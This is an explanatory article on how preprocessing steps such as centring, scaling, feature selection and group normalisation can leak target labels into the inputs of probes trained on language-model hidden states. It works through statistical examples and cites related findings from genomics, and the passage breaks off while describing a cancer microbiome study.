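# How preprocessing can leak the target into a probe's input

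## What is a probe, and how can preprocessing give it the answer?

A language model is a neural network that processes text through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from these hidden states while the language model stays fixed. That property, called the target, might be a word's part of speech, a city's coordinates, or whether a sentence is true.

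Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image networks and compared these probes to thermometers placed at different points in a machine. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea, though not the name, to 2015 work on word vectors. For a target with two values, the usual probe computes sigmoid(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels high probability.

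### The pipeline from hidden state to score

A researcher might want to know whether a language model represents truth. The researcher has 200 short statements, 100 true (such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan") and 100 false (such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada"), and the model's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. The target is each statement's label, "true" or "false".

A ten-token statement run through a 32-layer model yields 320 vectors, and the probe takes one. The researcher has to choose a layer and either choose a token or pool the tokens, usually by averaging their states. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose by experiment for the LLaMA-2 models. They copied hidden states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and looked for the positions where the copy changed the model's true-or-false output. They settled on the punctuation mark that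 ends the statement, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they used the statement's last word instead, the main axes of variation sometimes grouped statements by that word, with one cluster for all statements ending in "China", whether or not they were true.

The next steps are arithmetic. Centring subtracts a mean from every vector. Scaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with large values do not dominate. Dimension reduction replaces the 4,096 numbers with fewer, either by selecting coordinates or by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the states vary most and keeps the leading ones. Papers differ in the steps they use. Marks and Tegmark centre their data and fit probes without the constant b. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) centres and scales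 each state before passing it to a logistic probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also chooses the layer by its cross-validated score. Here, preprocessing means every step between the network's hidden states and the vector that the probe receives, and the probe input means that final vector.

Suppose the researcher trains the probe on 160 of the 200 statements. Requiring w·h + b to equal +1 on the true statements and −1 on the false ones gives 160 equations in 4,097 unknowns. Unless the states are degenerate, this system has infinitely many solutions, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. A perfect training score is therefore not evidence that the states encode truth. To test the probe, the researcher keeps the other 40 statements out of all fitting and scores it only on those. A probe that guesses gets about 20 of the 40 right,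 and gets 28 or more right less than 1% of the time. Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, and a probe that guesses has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

Researchers usually conclude from a high held-out score that the network represents the target. Belinkov's review notes that they describe this with terms such as the "quality", "readability" and "extractability" of the information, often without defining them precisely. The review also warns that a good score does not establish that the network uses the information. Preprocessing raises a more basic problem. The score measures how well the probe predicts the target from its input, so to draw a conclusion about the hidden state, researchers have to assume that no step between the hidden state and that input supplied the answer.

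### What a step can add

Preprocessing leakage is target information that the probe can use because of a preprocessing step rather than because the hidden state under study provides it. Information theory can define much of this leakage precisely. Suppose Y is the target, H is the hidden state and Z is the probe input. The mutual information I(Y; Z) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing Z. With equal numbers of true and false statements, it is at most one bit.

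If Z is a fixed function of H, then I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; H). This is the data-processing inequality, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, brought it into the theory of probing. The proof is short, and it also locates the leaks. The information that H and Z hold jointly about Y splits in two ways:

I(Y; H) + I(Y; Z | H) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; H | Z)

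Rearranged, this gives

I(Y; Z) = I(Y; H) + I(Y; Z | H) − I(Y; H | Z).

The last term is the information about the target that the step discards. The middle term, I(Y; Z | H), is what Z reveals about the target once H is known. When Z is a function of H alone, this term is zero, and the inequality follows. If Z also depends on a further input S, the middle term can be positive, but it cannot exceed I(Y; S | H), the information S carries about the target beyond the hidden state. So a step can add information about truth only if it uses an input outside the hidden state that is informative about truth.

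This means that some steps that look suspicious are safe. Suppose a researcher estimates means, scales or principal components from the 160 training statements, perhaps even using their labels. If the 40 held-out statements are independent draws, these estimates contain no information about the held-out labels, so using them to preprocess the held-out statements leaks nothing. But if the same fact appears in both sets in slightly different words, both the preprocessing and the probe can carry its label from the training set to the held-out set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* guards against a version of this problem. States along one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so the experiment splits the data by question, and no probe is tested on a chain it was trained on.

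New information can come from only a few places, and the most direct is the example's own label. Suppose the hidden states are pure noise, with unit variance in each of the 4,096 coordinates, and a step subtracts one fixed vector from the true statements and another from the false ones. If the two vectors differ by only 0.1 in each coordinate, nobody would notice the difference in a plot of any single coordinate, but over all of them the class means are 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 standard deviations apart. The step raises the information about truth from zero bits in the hidden state to more than 0.99 bits in the probe input. A simple probe that takes the difference between the two class means of 160 training statements would classify about 96% of held-out statements correctly. (Sampling error in that difference has a length of about 10.1, which keeps the accuracy from being higher.) A step that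 treats each class, template or source separately can do the same thing by accident.

Other examples can also reveal a statement's label. If a held-out set has exactly 20 true and 20 false statements, the labels of any 39 determine the label of the fortieth. More realistically, a dataset may pair each true statement with a false one, and a preprocessing step may subtract the partner's state from each statement's state. Each probe input then depends on both statements, and the order of subtraction may depend on the label.

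Side inputs are everything else that enters the calculation, such as tokens outside the statement or the statement's length. If the prompt ends with "This statement is: TRUE" and the pipeline averages over all its tokens, the probe can get the answer from the last word. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a test during training, avoids a subtler leak by taking states only from the text before the reference answer. A state computed after that answer depends on it, so a probe could pick up how plausible the model finds the answer, which is close to detecting whether the model would have got the question right.

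### Information that is present and information a probe can use

Two problems remain even when a step obeys the inequality. One is that the step may fail to remove what the researcher meant to remove. The inequality sets only an upper limit on how much information survives, and an invertible step preserves all of it. For example, a state might have just two coordinates, (t, 1), where t grows with the length of the statement. To remove the effect of length, a researcher rescales every vector to norm 1. All the norms are now equal, but t can still be recovered by dividing the first coordinate by the second. If the probe then succeeds with the help of t, the information did come from the hidden state, but the researcher would be wrong to claim that length can no longer explain the score.

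The other problem is that a preprocessing step may do computation that we then credit to the network. A vector can contain information that a particular probe cannot use. Pimentel and colleagues show that the presence of information alone means little. Under the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same vectors, the states of the language model BERT hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. By the same argument, a network's states have as much mutual information with the truth of a statement as the text does, regardless of any probe.

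Alain and Bengio had this puzzle in mind from the start. Each layer of an image classifier can only lose information about the picture's class, yet their linear probes did better the deeper they went. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. They concluded that such networks are about making information computationally convenient. (Preprocessing played some part in those numbers too. They averaged each channel over all image positions, which leaves three numbers for the input photograph and 2,048 for the last block, so the probes at the two ends had very different amounts to work with.)

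Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formalized the distinction in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. For a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes, they compare the lowest average log loss that any member can reach with and without the input. The difference is the usable information, or V-information. If the family contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. For a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so processing the input can increase V-information. In their example, someone with unlimited computing power learns as much from an encrypted message as from the plain one, but a reader with realistic computing power can predict almost nothing until the message is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) clarifies that such a step creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use.

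In a variant of the truth probe, the 200 statements fall into four groups of 50, according to whether the city and country match and whether the sentence contains "not". Suppose that two coordinates of the hidden state hold everything relevant. Coordinate a is +1 when city and country match and −1 otherwise, and coordinate n is +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for one with "not". A statement is true exactly when a × n = +1, so the state holds the full bit. But the label is not correlated with either a or n alone, and the logistic probe with the lowest loss gives every statement a probability of one half, so its usable information is zero. (A hard threshold could get three of the four groups right, but never all four.) If a preprocessing step appends the product a × n as another coordinate, the linear probe becomes perfect. The step is fixed, works on one state at a time and uses no labels,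 so testing on held-out data would not expose it. The conclusion "the network represents truth linearly" would still be false, because the network represented match and negation separately and the preprocessing multiplied them.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe the "work" a function does for whoever uses its output, and treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. On that view, a probing experiment should measure the network's work, and a nonlinear preprocessing step implicitly changes the hypothesis being tested. Centring and scaling do not change it, because if z = (h − m)/s with fixed m and s, any linear function of z is also a linear function of h, with different weights. These steps can still change the score slightly when training penalises large weights, because they change how large the weights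 must be to compute the same function.

A nonlinear step can make a target much easier for a linear probe to read, even if the step is random. Alain and Bengio tested a small network for handwritten digits before any training, with random weights, and found that its layers already cut the linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. Most of the gain came from the first rectifier, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden variables through a fixed set of random cosines and then through a small network with random weights. At a width of about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, just as it did from a network trained for the purpose. The paper is about networks, but the same random map would have the same effect if it were placed between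 a network and a probe. It is less clear how well this would work with 200 statements and a target as complex as truth, since the simulation had only two smooth variables and plenty of data.

The routes differ in whether a probe with no limits on its form or training data could have reached the same score from the hidden state alone, and this difference matters for diagnosis.

| Where the advantage comes from | Typical steps | Could an unlimited probe match it from the hidden state? |
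|---|---|---|
| The example's own label | Normalising each class or template separately | Not in general |
| Other examples | Fitting statistics before the data split; subtracting a paired state | Not in general |
| Side inputs | Pooling over answer tokens; steps that depend on length | Not in general |
| A quantity that the step failed to remove | Rescaling to unit norm; regressing out a confound, a variable that could explain the probe's success | Yes |
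| Computation inside the step | Products, rectifiers, random features, a second network | Yes |

### Two faults that preprocessing does not cause

A probe may be flexible enough to learn the task by itself. With several nonlinear layers and enough data, the truth probe could learn to multiply a by n without any help from preprocessing. Belinkov describes the standard check for this, a control task with random labels that a probe can fit only by memorising. Pimentel and colleagues reject the worry. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, they argue, the best probe is the most accurate one, and learning the task is no different from finding the information. For a perfect probe, an invertible preprocessing step makes no difference, and only steps that bring in outside information still count as leaks. But actual probes are far from perfect, so a measured score always depends on what one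 particular probe could use. Pimentel and colleagues' own estimates gave BERT more information about parts of speech than fastText, a method with one fixed vector per word, in only five of eleven languages. In theory BERT can never have less, and they attribute the reversals to the difficulty of training on finite data.

The labels may also correlate with the wording of the statements. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the text of Marks and Tegmark's statements alone, without any language model. On most of the datasets, these classifiers did no better than chance. On two sets of number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventty-four", they reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a truth probe trained and tested within those sets shows little beyond what can be predicted from the words. Changing the preprocessing would not fix this, because the wording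 is a real part of the input that the network's states encode. Testing on different material helps. When Garg trained on the number sentences and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier's accuracy fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97.

Sometimes the training data cannot show, even in principle, what a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines data in which the true answer and the prescribed answer always coincide, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Negation causes a similar problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements and found them nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. The four-group example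 would produce the same result, because n is always +1 among plain sentences. Truth and a are therefore identical there, and a probe that has learned a gets every sentence with "not" backwards. Probes from the middle layers did work on negated statements.

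## Does it matter if scaling, PCA or feature selection is fitted before the data are split?

Fitting a step before the data are split matters most when the step uses the labels. If a researcher picks features by their correlation with the target before splitting the data, a probe trained on pure noise can score about 90% on held-out examples. Steps that don't use the labels, such as centring and PCA, usually distort the score less, and they can lower it as well as raise it.

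With only a few hundred examples, researchers often replace the single split with cross-validation. They divide the data into parts called folds, hold out each fold in turn, train on the others and average the scores. Leave-one-out cross-validation puts a single example in each fold. Under either scheme, the mistake is to estimate some quantity from all the examples, including those that will later be held out.

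### Selecting dimensions by their correlation with the label

Suppose a researcher has 100 statements, 50 true and 50 false, whose hidden states are pure noise. Each of the 4,096 dimensions is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so no probe's expected accuracy on new statements can exceed 50%. The researcher computes each dimension's correlation with the label over all 100 statements, keeps the 20 dimensions with the largest correlations in absolute value, and only then splits the data.

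If the dimensions are unrelated to the target, each one's correlation with it over 100 examples has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1. The 20 chosen dimensions are 0.49% of the 4,096, and a normal variable falls more than 2.8 standard deviations from its mean about that often. Their correlations are therefore at least about 0.28 in absolute value, and about 0.31 on average.

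Those correlations were computed partly from the held-out statements, so they appear in the held-out data too. If we flip the sign of the negatively correlated dimensions, a true statement averages about +0.31 in each chosen dimension and a false one about −0.31, in both parts of the data. A probe that adds up the 20 coordinates gives a true statement a score with mean 20 × 0.31 = 6.2 and standard deviation √20 ≈ 4.5. The probe is correct when this score is positive, which happens with probability Φ(6.2/4.5) ≈ 0.92, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

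A trained probe also has to estimate its weights, which lowers its accuracy a little. A probe that uses the difference between the class means of 80 training statements gets about 0.90 on the other 20. Each dimension's correlation with the label is fixed over all 100 statements, so a dimension with a stronger correlation in the training part has a weaker one in the held-out part, and the probe gives it too much weight. The probe's accuracy on new statements is 0.50.

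If the researcher splits first and selects the dimensions using only the 80 training statements, the correlations in training are even stronger, at about 0.35. But they average zero on the held-out statements, and the score falls to the correct value of 0.50.

The error grows with the number of candidate features and shrinks with the number of examples used to choose among them. With 1,000 statements instead of 100, the same mistake gives about 0.65. With 100 statements and 65,536 candidates, it gives about 0.95. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, can have roughly that many candidates. Choosing "the 20 neurons most related to truth" or "the features that fire on deception" from the full dataset is the same procedure. Real neurons correlate with one another and autoencoder features are mostly zero, so these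 figures are only a rough guide to practice.

Cancer genomics researchers met this problem long before probing became popular, because their data also have few samples and many features, in their case thousands of genes. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, examined claims that a handful of genes could classify tumours almost without error. The published error rates came from either testing on the samples used to select the genes or running cross-validation after the selection. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the selection inside every fold on two published datasets, the error for small sets of genes was no longer zero. Later, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* described the bias as well known but still found it in "a fairly large number of publications".

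### Choosing the best layer

That comparison of gene selection methods also describes a milder version, in which the training data generate the candidate sets of genes but the validation data decide which set is best. Choosing a layer by its held-out score works the same way. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which carries any information about the label, and a researcher scores a probe for each layer on 40 held-out statements. Each accuracy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.079. The highest of 32 independent scores is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer scores about 0.66. The actual gain is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar states, so their scores are not independent. If the researcher also searches over token positions, penalties and numbers of principal components, the best score rises further.

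*Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* separates two sources of this optimism on microarray data: tuning a method's settings and picking the best performer among ten classification methods. It calls the second effect "drastic".

For probes with larger test sets, the effect can often be shown to be small. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden state at the first answer token to predict whether a language model's answer would be correct. Their hidden-state results are for the layer that scored best on the test set. With LLaMA-3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, that layer reached an accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.604 for always guessing the more common outcome. With 1,531 test questions, the standard error is about 0.011. Even if all 32 layers were equally good and their errors independent, picking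 the best would add only about 0.023, so it can't explain most of the 14-point advantage over guessing.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained probes on the features of three image networks, deliberately corrupting some of the training labels and varying the number of principal components (the rank) that the probe received. They report accuracy at the best rank found in hindsight and at the rank selected on a validation set. The hindsight accuracy is 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points higher across six settings, partly because the probes in the validation protocol were trained on 4,000 images instead of 5,000. With 10,000 test images and at most 15 ranks to choose from, choosing the rank in hindsight can raise the measured accuracy only slightly.

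The number of components kept mattered far more. On EfficientNet-B0 with 40% of labels corrupted, accuracy rose from 49.0% with all 1,280 components to 85.0% with about 60. This happened because a probe with fewer inputs is less able to fit wrong labels, not because of a leak.

A probe's accuracy can also be too high to be explained by choosing the best layer. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, probed a small Qwen model for whether an option favours the short or the long term, and accuracy peaked at 99.2% in layer 26. Picking among a few dozen layers could not lift a chance-level probe that high on a test set of reasonable size. It is less certain that layer 26 is the best layer to probe, because the accuracies of adjacent layers may differ by less than the sampling error. Adding a vector to the model's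 states shifted its preferences most at layers 19 to 22, rather than at layer 26.

### Steps that ignore the labels

Statisticians long treated label-free preprocessing steps as safe. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie and colleagues, warns against using labels to select features before cross-validation but allows screening that ignores them. For example, one could keep the 1,000 predictors with the highest variance across all 50 samples. The book argues that this filter gives the predictors no unfair advantage because it does not use the class labels.

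Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, dispute this. They consider a transformation T fitted on the inputs of all n training and m held-out examples, and a predictor f trained on the n transformed training examples with their labels. They define the bias as

bias = E[e_val − e_gen],

where e_val is the average loss on the held-out examples and e_gen is the expected loss on a new example that passes through the same T and f. A positive bias means that the predictor looks worse than it is. If T depends only on the training inputs, the bias is zero. Otherwise T has adapted to the held-out examples in a way that it has not adapted to new ones.

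Their main example follows the textbook closely. In one version the data have 100 features, four of them magnified, and the response is a linear function of all 100. The pipeline keeps the eight features with the highest variance over all the data, then fits a linear regression. In every setting they simulated, the held-out error was higher than the error on new data. A held-out example with an extreme value in some feature raises that feature's variance, which makes the feature more likely to be selected. Held-out examples therefore tend to have larger values in the selected features than new examples do, which magnifies the effect of any mistake in the coefficients.

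The textbook is right that the filter gave the predictors no advantage in this example, but the error estimate was still wrong enough to mislead. With heavy-tailed features and 20 to 25 training examples, the regression had a higher held-out error than a rule that always predicts zero but a lower error on new data, so a researcher who relied on the held-out error would have rejected the better model.

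In the second example the bias usually runs the other way. The input is one of C equally common categories, and the pipeline pools any category that appears fewer than M times in the whole dataset into a "rare" group, for which it predicts zero. With M = 2, leave-one-out scoring and no noise, the bias is

−(n/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ,

which is always negative. With 20 categories and 20 training examples, the reported error is 0.36 and the true error 0.72. The held-out example counts towards its own category, so a single training example from that category is enough to keep it out of the rare group. A new example gets no such help. In simulations with M = 4, the sign depended on the noise level and on the size of the held-out set.

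The third example divides each feature by its standard deviation over all the data before fitting a Lasso, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero. The larger a held-out value is, the more it inflates its feature's standard deviation, which shrinks the rescaled feature and leads the Lasso to suppress it more. With five features, the held-out error was too high throughout, and Moscovich and Rosset prove that the bias is positive in a simplified, noise-free version. With 10,000 features, the error was not consistently too high.

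In all three examples, the bias vanishes when the number of features or categories stays fixed and the sample grows. When the sample stays fixed and the number of features p grows, the bias can increase without limit. In a simplified version of the first example, with one selected feature and one held-out observation, it approaches p/n. Some of this growth comes from the setup, because the response is a sum of p terms and has variance p. Divided by that variance, the bias approaches 1/n. Changing the size of the held-out set does not solve the problem, since leave-one-out and two-fold cross-validation gave biases of similar size.

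Fitting preprocessing before the split can bias the held-out score even when the sample is large. Moscovich and Rosset construct a step that leaves every example in the dataset unchanged and replaces any other input with one fixed vector. The held-out score looks normal, but the predictor is useless on new data. For ordinary steps such as standardisation, whose estimates stabilise as the sample grows, they expect the bias to disappear if the learning method is not too sensitive to small changes in its input.

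In a 2015 study of gene data, Hornung and colleagues found that cross-validation gave overly optimistic results when they fitted PCA to the full dataset beforehand rather than repeating it inside each fold. In the same study, fitting a multi-step normalisation procedure for gene arrays before the split made no substantial difference.

### Centring, worked through

The examples in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* all contain a real relationship between input and response. On pure noise, if the labels are independent coin tosses, a preprocessing step that doesn't use the labels cannot by itself raise expected accuracy above one half, because the held-out label is independent of everything the pipeline uses. Probing datasets often break this condition because they contain exactly as many true statements as false ones, so the training labels carry information about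 the held-out labels.

Centring uses no labels, but the choice of mean can still matter if the probe has no constant term. A probe with a free constant b can absorb whatever mean the researcher subtracts, provided that training does not penalise b.

In one example, a researcher has N noise states in d dimensions, half labelled true and half false. The researcher subtracts the mean of all N from each state, then holds out one state, z. The probe's weight vector w is the sum of the remaining true states minus the sum of the remaining false ones. When the classes are the same size, this is proportional to the difference between their means. The probe classifies z as true if w·z is positive.

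After centring, the N states add up to zero, so any two of them have a slightly negative dot product, −d/N on average. If the held-out state is a true one, the training set contains N/2 − 1 true states and N/2 false ones. The true states contribute −(N/2 − 1)d/N to the expected score. The false states enter w with a minus sign, so they contribute +(N/2)d/N. The total is +d/N, which favours the correct answer. By the same argument, a false state gets −d/N. The standard deviation of the score is about √(d(N − 2)), and the apparent accuracy is therefore

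Φ( (d/N) / √(d(N − 2)) ) = Φ( √d / (N√(N − 2)) ).

With 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64. For 20 examples, the fraction is 64/(20 × 4.24) = 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.77. For 200 examples, the fraction is 0.023 and the accuracy is 0.51. If the researcher instead centres the data using only the training states, the accuracy is 0.50 for both sample sizes.

Researchers can easily avoid this leak, even by accident. The two contributions cancel on average if the researcher divides each class sum by its own number of examples, or if every fold holds equally many true and false statements. At the sample sizes common in probing, centring on the whole dataset is bad practice but is unlikely to explain a high score.

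### Scores below chance

A score can also fall far below one half when the data are balanced. In the simplest case, the probe does not use the hidden state and always predicts the more common label in its training set. With 100 true and 100 false statements and leave-one-out scoring, holding out a true statement leaves 99 true and 100 false ones, so the probe predicts "false". When a false statement is held out, it predicts "true". Every prediction is therefore wrong, and the accuracy is 0%. The AUROC is also 0 if the researcher pools the predicted probabilities from all the folds, because every false statement gets a slightly higher probability of being true than every true statement.

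A less artificial case came up in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online post about the language model LLaMA-2-13B. The post reports that linear probes can read the XOR of two yes-or-no properties, which is true when exactly one of them holds, even when the model has no obvious use for it. For comparison, the post also gives results for probes on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. A commenter asked how some of those probes could score below 50%, since a probe that finds only noise should predict the more common class.

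The author traced the problem to the split. The data were two sets of 1,500 statements about cities, and the probes had 5,120 dimensions. The author trained on a random 80% of each set and tested on the rest. Over the full dataset, a word such as "India" has no correlation with truth. If the split puts more true statements about India into the training data, it leaves more false ones in the held-out data. A probe that learns to associate "India" with truth will get those held-out statements wrong.

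The effect can be large for a single word. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true, and eight go into the training part. In 20 of the 45 possible splits, the training part has a majority of one label and both held-out statements have the other. A probe that follows the majority gets neither right. In the other 25 splits, the training part has four statements of each label and the held-out part has one of each, so any fixed guess gets one right. The average accuracy is 5/18, or about 28%.

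Commenters suggested drawing the training and held-out sets independently, with replacement, from the full dataset. This removes the negative dependence but lets the same statement appear in both sets. With the suggested 500 training draws from each set of 1,500, about 28% of held-out draws would also be in the training data. A probe with 5,120 weights can memorise 1,000 training examples, so it would score about 64% on pure noise. Using more data is a better remedy. The author reran the experiment on 10,000 generated inputs to check that the very low scores did not recur at that size.

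### Keeping related examples in one fold

The statements in the India example share a word, but statements often share much more, and separating related statements into training and test sets can then produce almost any score. Suppose 200 statements form 100 pairs, and half the variance of each hidden state comes from a component it shares with its partner, such as the city they both mention. The rest is noise, and nothing in the states relates to truth. The researcher uses the summed probe from the centring example, without centring, and scores it with leave-one-out.

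The held-out statement's partner is always in the training set, and it shifts the score toward its own label by an average of 4,096/2 = 2,048. If each pair is two wordings of one fact, with the same label, this shift is toward the correct answer. The other 198 statements add noise with a standard deviation of about 1,100, so the probe scores about 97%. If each pair is a true and a false statement about the same city, the shift is toward the wrong answer. The shared components of the other pairs now cancel, which reduces the noise to about 640, and the probe gets fewer than one statement in a thousand right. In either case, holding out both members of a pair together brings the accuracy back to 50%.

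Researchers should therefore keep each group of related examples in a single fold. A group could be a fact with all its paraphrases, a statement with its negation, or every state from one chain of reasoning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues built two datasets of 500 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. In such data, both answers to a question belong on the same side of the split. If the claim is that a probe generalises to new cities or topics, all the statements about a city or topic must also stay together.

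### How common is the mistake?

Moscovich and Rosset reviewed a year and a half of articles in the journal *Science* and found 20 that used cross-validated prediction. Seven of them (35%) had applied a preprocessing step that didn't use the labels to the entire dataset before cross-validation. Three filtered categories by how often they occurred, two standardised features, one cut a continuous variable at its percentiles, and one ran PCA. This count does not measure how much any of the seven results would change if the step were fitted on the training data alone.

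None of the probing studies discussed here includes a similar count for probing papers, so it is unknown how common the error is in that field. Some recent papers clearly avoid it. Wang and Zhang compute the mean and the principal components from the training features and apply them unchanged to the test features. Liu and colleagues compute the means and standard deviations for their z-scores from a separate part of the data that they use for neither training nor testing.

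They also compared classifiers with and without z-scoring and found virtually identical performance. This is weak evidence that scaling is harmless in general, because their classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each compare one coordinate at a time with a threshold. Rescaling a coordinate moves the threshold but leaves the possible decisions the same, so it should hardly affect a forest. It could have more effect on a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights. The comparison also does not test fitting the scaling before the split, since their scaling statistics came from separate data.

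### The correct order of steps

Moscovich and Rosset recommend treating preprocessing as part of the learning algorithm, so that each fold repeats all of it. For a probe, this gives the following order:

1. Group related examples and assign whole groups to folds.
2. Set one fold aside. From the remaining folds only, estimate every mean, scale and principal component, and select any neurons or features.
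3. Choose the layer, token position, number of dimensions and penalty by a second round of cross-validation within those remaining folds, repeating step 2 in each inner split.
4. Train the probe on the transformed training examples.
5. Apply the frozen transformation and the frozen probe to the fold set aside, and record the score.
6. Repeat from step 2 for the next fold, and average the scores.

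Each choice that depends on a score needs its own layer of held-out data, so step 3 nests one cross-validation inside another. *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* gives explicit formulae for the layers that gene selection requires. For large datasets, a single split into training, validation and test sets serves the same purpose with less computation.

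The pipeline module in the Python library scikit-learn handles much of this automatically, as do similar tools in R and Spark. Other tools make the right order harder to follow. The user guide of LIBSVM, a widely used package for training classifiers, recommends scaling the whole dataset before splitting it. Researchers may also receive features that someone else has already standardised or filtered, and they then can't follow the right order unless they can get the raw states. Some steps are unsafe even in the right order. For example, subtracting a separate mean for each class requires the held-out statement's own label at step 5, however carefully the researcher estimated those means.

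## Can normalising by group, or regressing out a confound, write the label into the features?

Subtracting each class's mean from its examples can make pure noise almost perfectly separable, leave a linear probe with no signal to use, or drive the probe's held-out accuracy to zero, depending on where the means come from. A weaker form of the problem affects any group normalisation whose groups correlate with the target, as well as confound regression, which predicts each feature from a confound and keeps only the residual.

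### Centring each class on its own mean

Suppose again that the hidden states are pure noise, with 4,096 independent dimensions of unit variance. A researcher computes the mean state of each class from a reference set of 100 true and 100 false statements. In a fresh dataset, the researcher subtracts the "true" mean from the state of every true statement and the "false" mean from the state of every false one.

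Both means should be zero, but each has a sampling error with variance 1/100 in every dimension. Their difference has variance 2/100 per dimension, so its length over all the dimensions is about

√(4,096 × 2/100) ≈ 9.05.

After the subtraction, the class means of the new data are about 9 standard deviations apart. An ideal linear probe, with its threshold halfway between them, makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds 4.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in a million. A probe that has to learn the direction from 160 training statements still gets about 99.9% of held-out statements right. A larger reference set shrinks the gap between the means. The trained probe's accuracy falls to about 65% with 1,000 reference statements per class and about 52% with 10,000.

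The score would be the same if the network did represent truth. If true and false statements have different mean states, the reference means differ in the same way, so the subtraction cancels the difference and leaves only sampling error. As long as the classes differ only in their means, the 99.9% depends on the number of dimensions and the sizes of the datasets, not on anything the network computed.

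The outcome changes completely if the researcher computes the class means on the same 160 statements that train the probe. The centred states of each class now sum to zero, so the average of w·z + b is b for the true statements and also b for the false ones, whatever w is. The probe can no longer output +1 for the first group and −1 for the second, as it could on the uncentred states. The log loss is convex, which means that the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. No choice of w can therefore beat w = 0, and the trained probe gives every statement the same probability. (Some concept-erasure methods, which delete a property from hidden states, rely on the same fact.)

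A third variant centres each class using all 200 statements and then splits the data. Each class now sums to zero across the training and held-out parts combined. With 80 training and 20 held-out statements per class, each class's held-out mean is therefore on the opposite side of zero from its training mean and four times as far from zero. A probe that uses the difference between the training means gets essentially every held-out statement wrong.

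None of these variants can run on a statement whose label is unknown. Guessing the label does not help, because the probe then returns the guess. With the 99.9% probe, subtracting the "true" mean from a new statement's features nearly always produces the answer "true", and subtracting the "false" mean from the same features nearly always produces "false".

Normalising by group can leak the label even when the groups only partly match the classes. Suppose that 90% of the statements in one template are true, but only 10% of those in another, and that the researcher centres by template to stop the probe from using the template as a shortcut. If the template means come from a separate reference set of 100 statements each, the two templates end up 9 standard deviations apart, and the probe scores about 90% on pure noise by identifying the template. If the means come from the probe's own training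 statements, it scores 50%. A separate reference set is safe for estimating one overall mean, but for group means it is riskier than the training data.

### The cancer microbiome signatures

The best-documented case comes from cancer research. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020) reported that different cancers carry different mixtures of microbes, based on 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of sequenced tumours and normal tissue. The study found a distinctive microbial signature in 32 of 33 cancer types, and most of its classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate.

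Their pipeline took the DNA and RNA fragments (reads) that did not match the human genome and counted how many matched each of 1,993 microbial genera. It then normalised the counts with Voom-SNM to remove batch effects, differences caused by the hospital or sequencing centre rather than by biology. Voom puts the counts on a logarithmic scale. SNM, short for supervised normalisation of microarrays, models each feature using wanted and unwanted variables, then subtracts the contribution of the unwanted ones.

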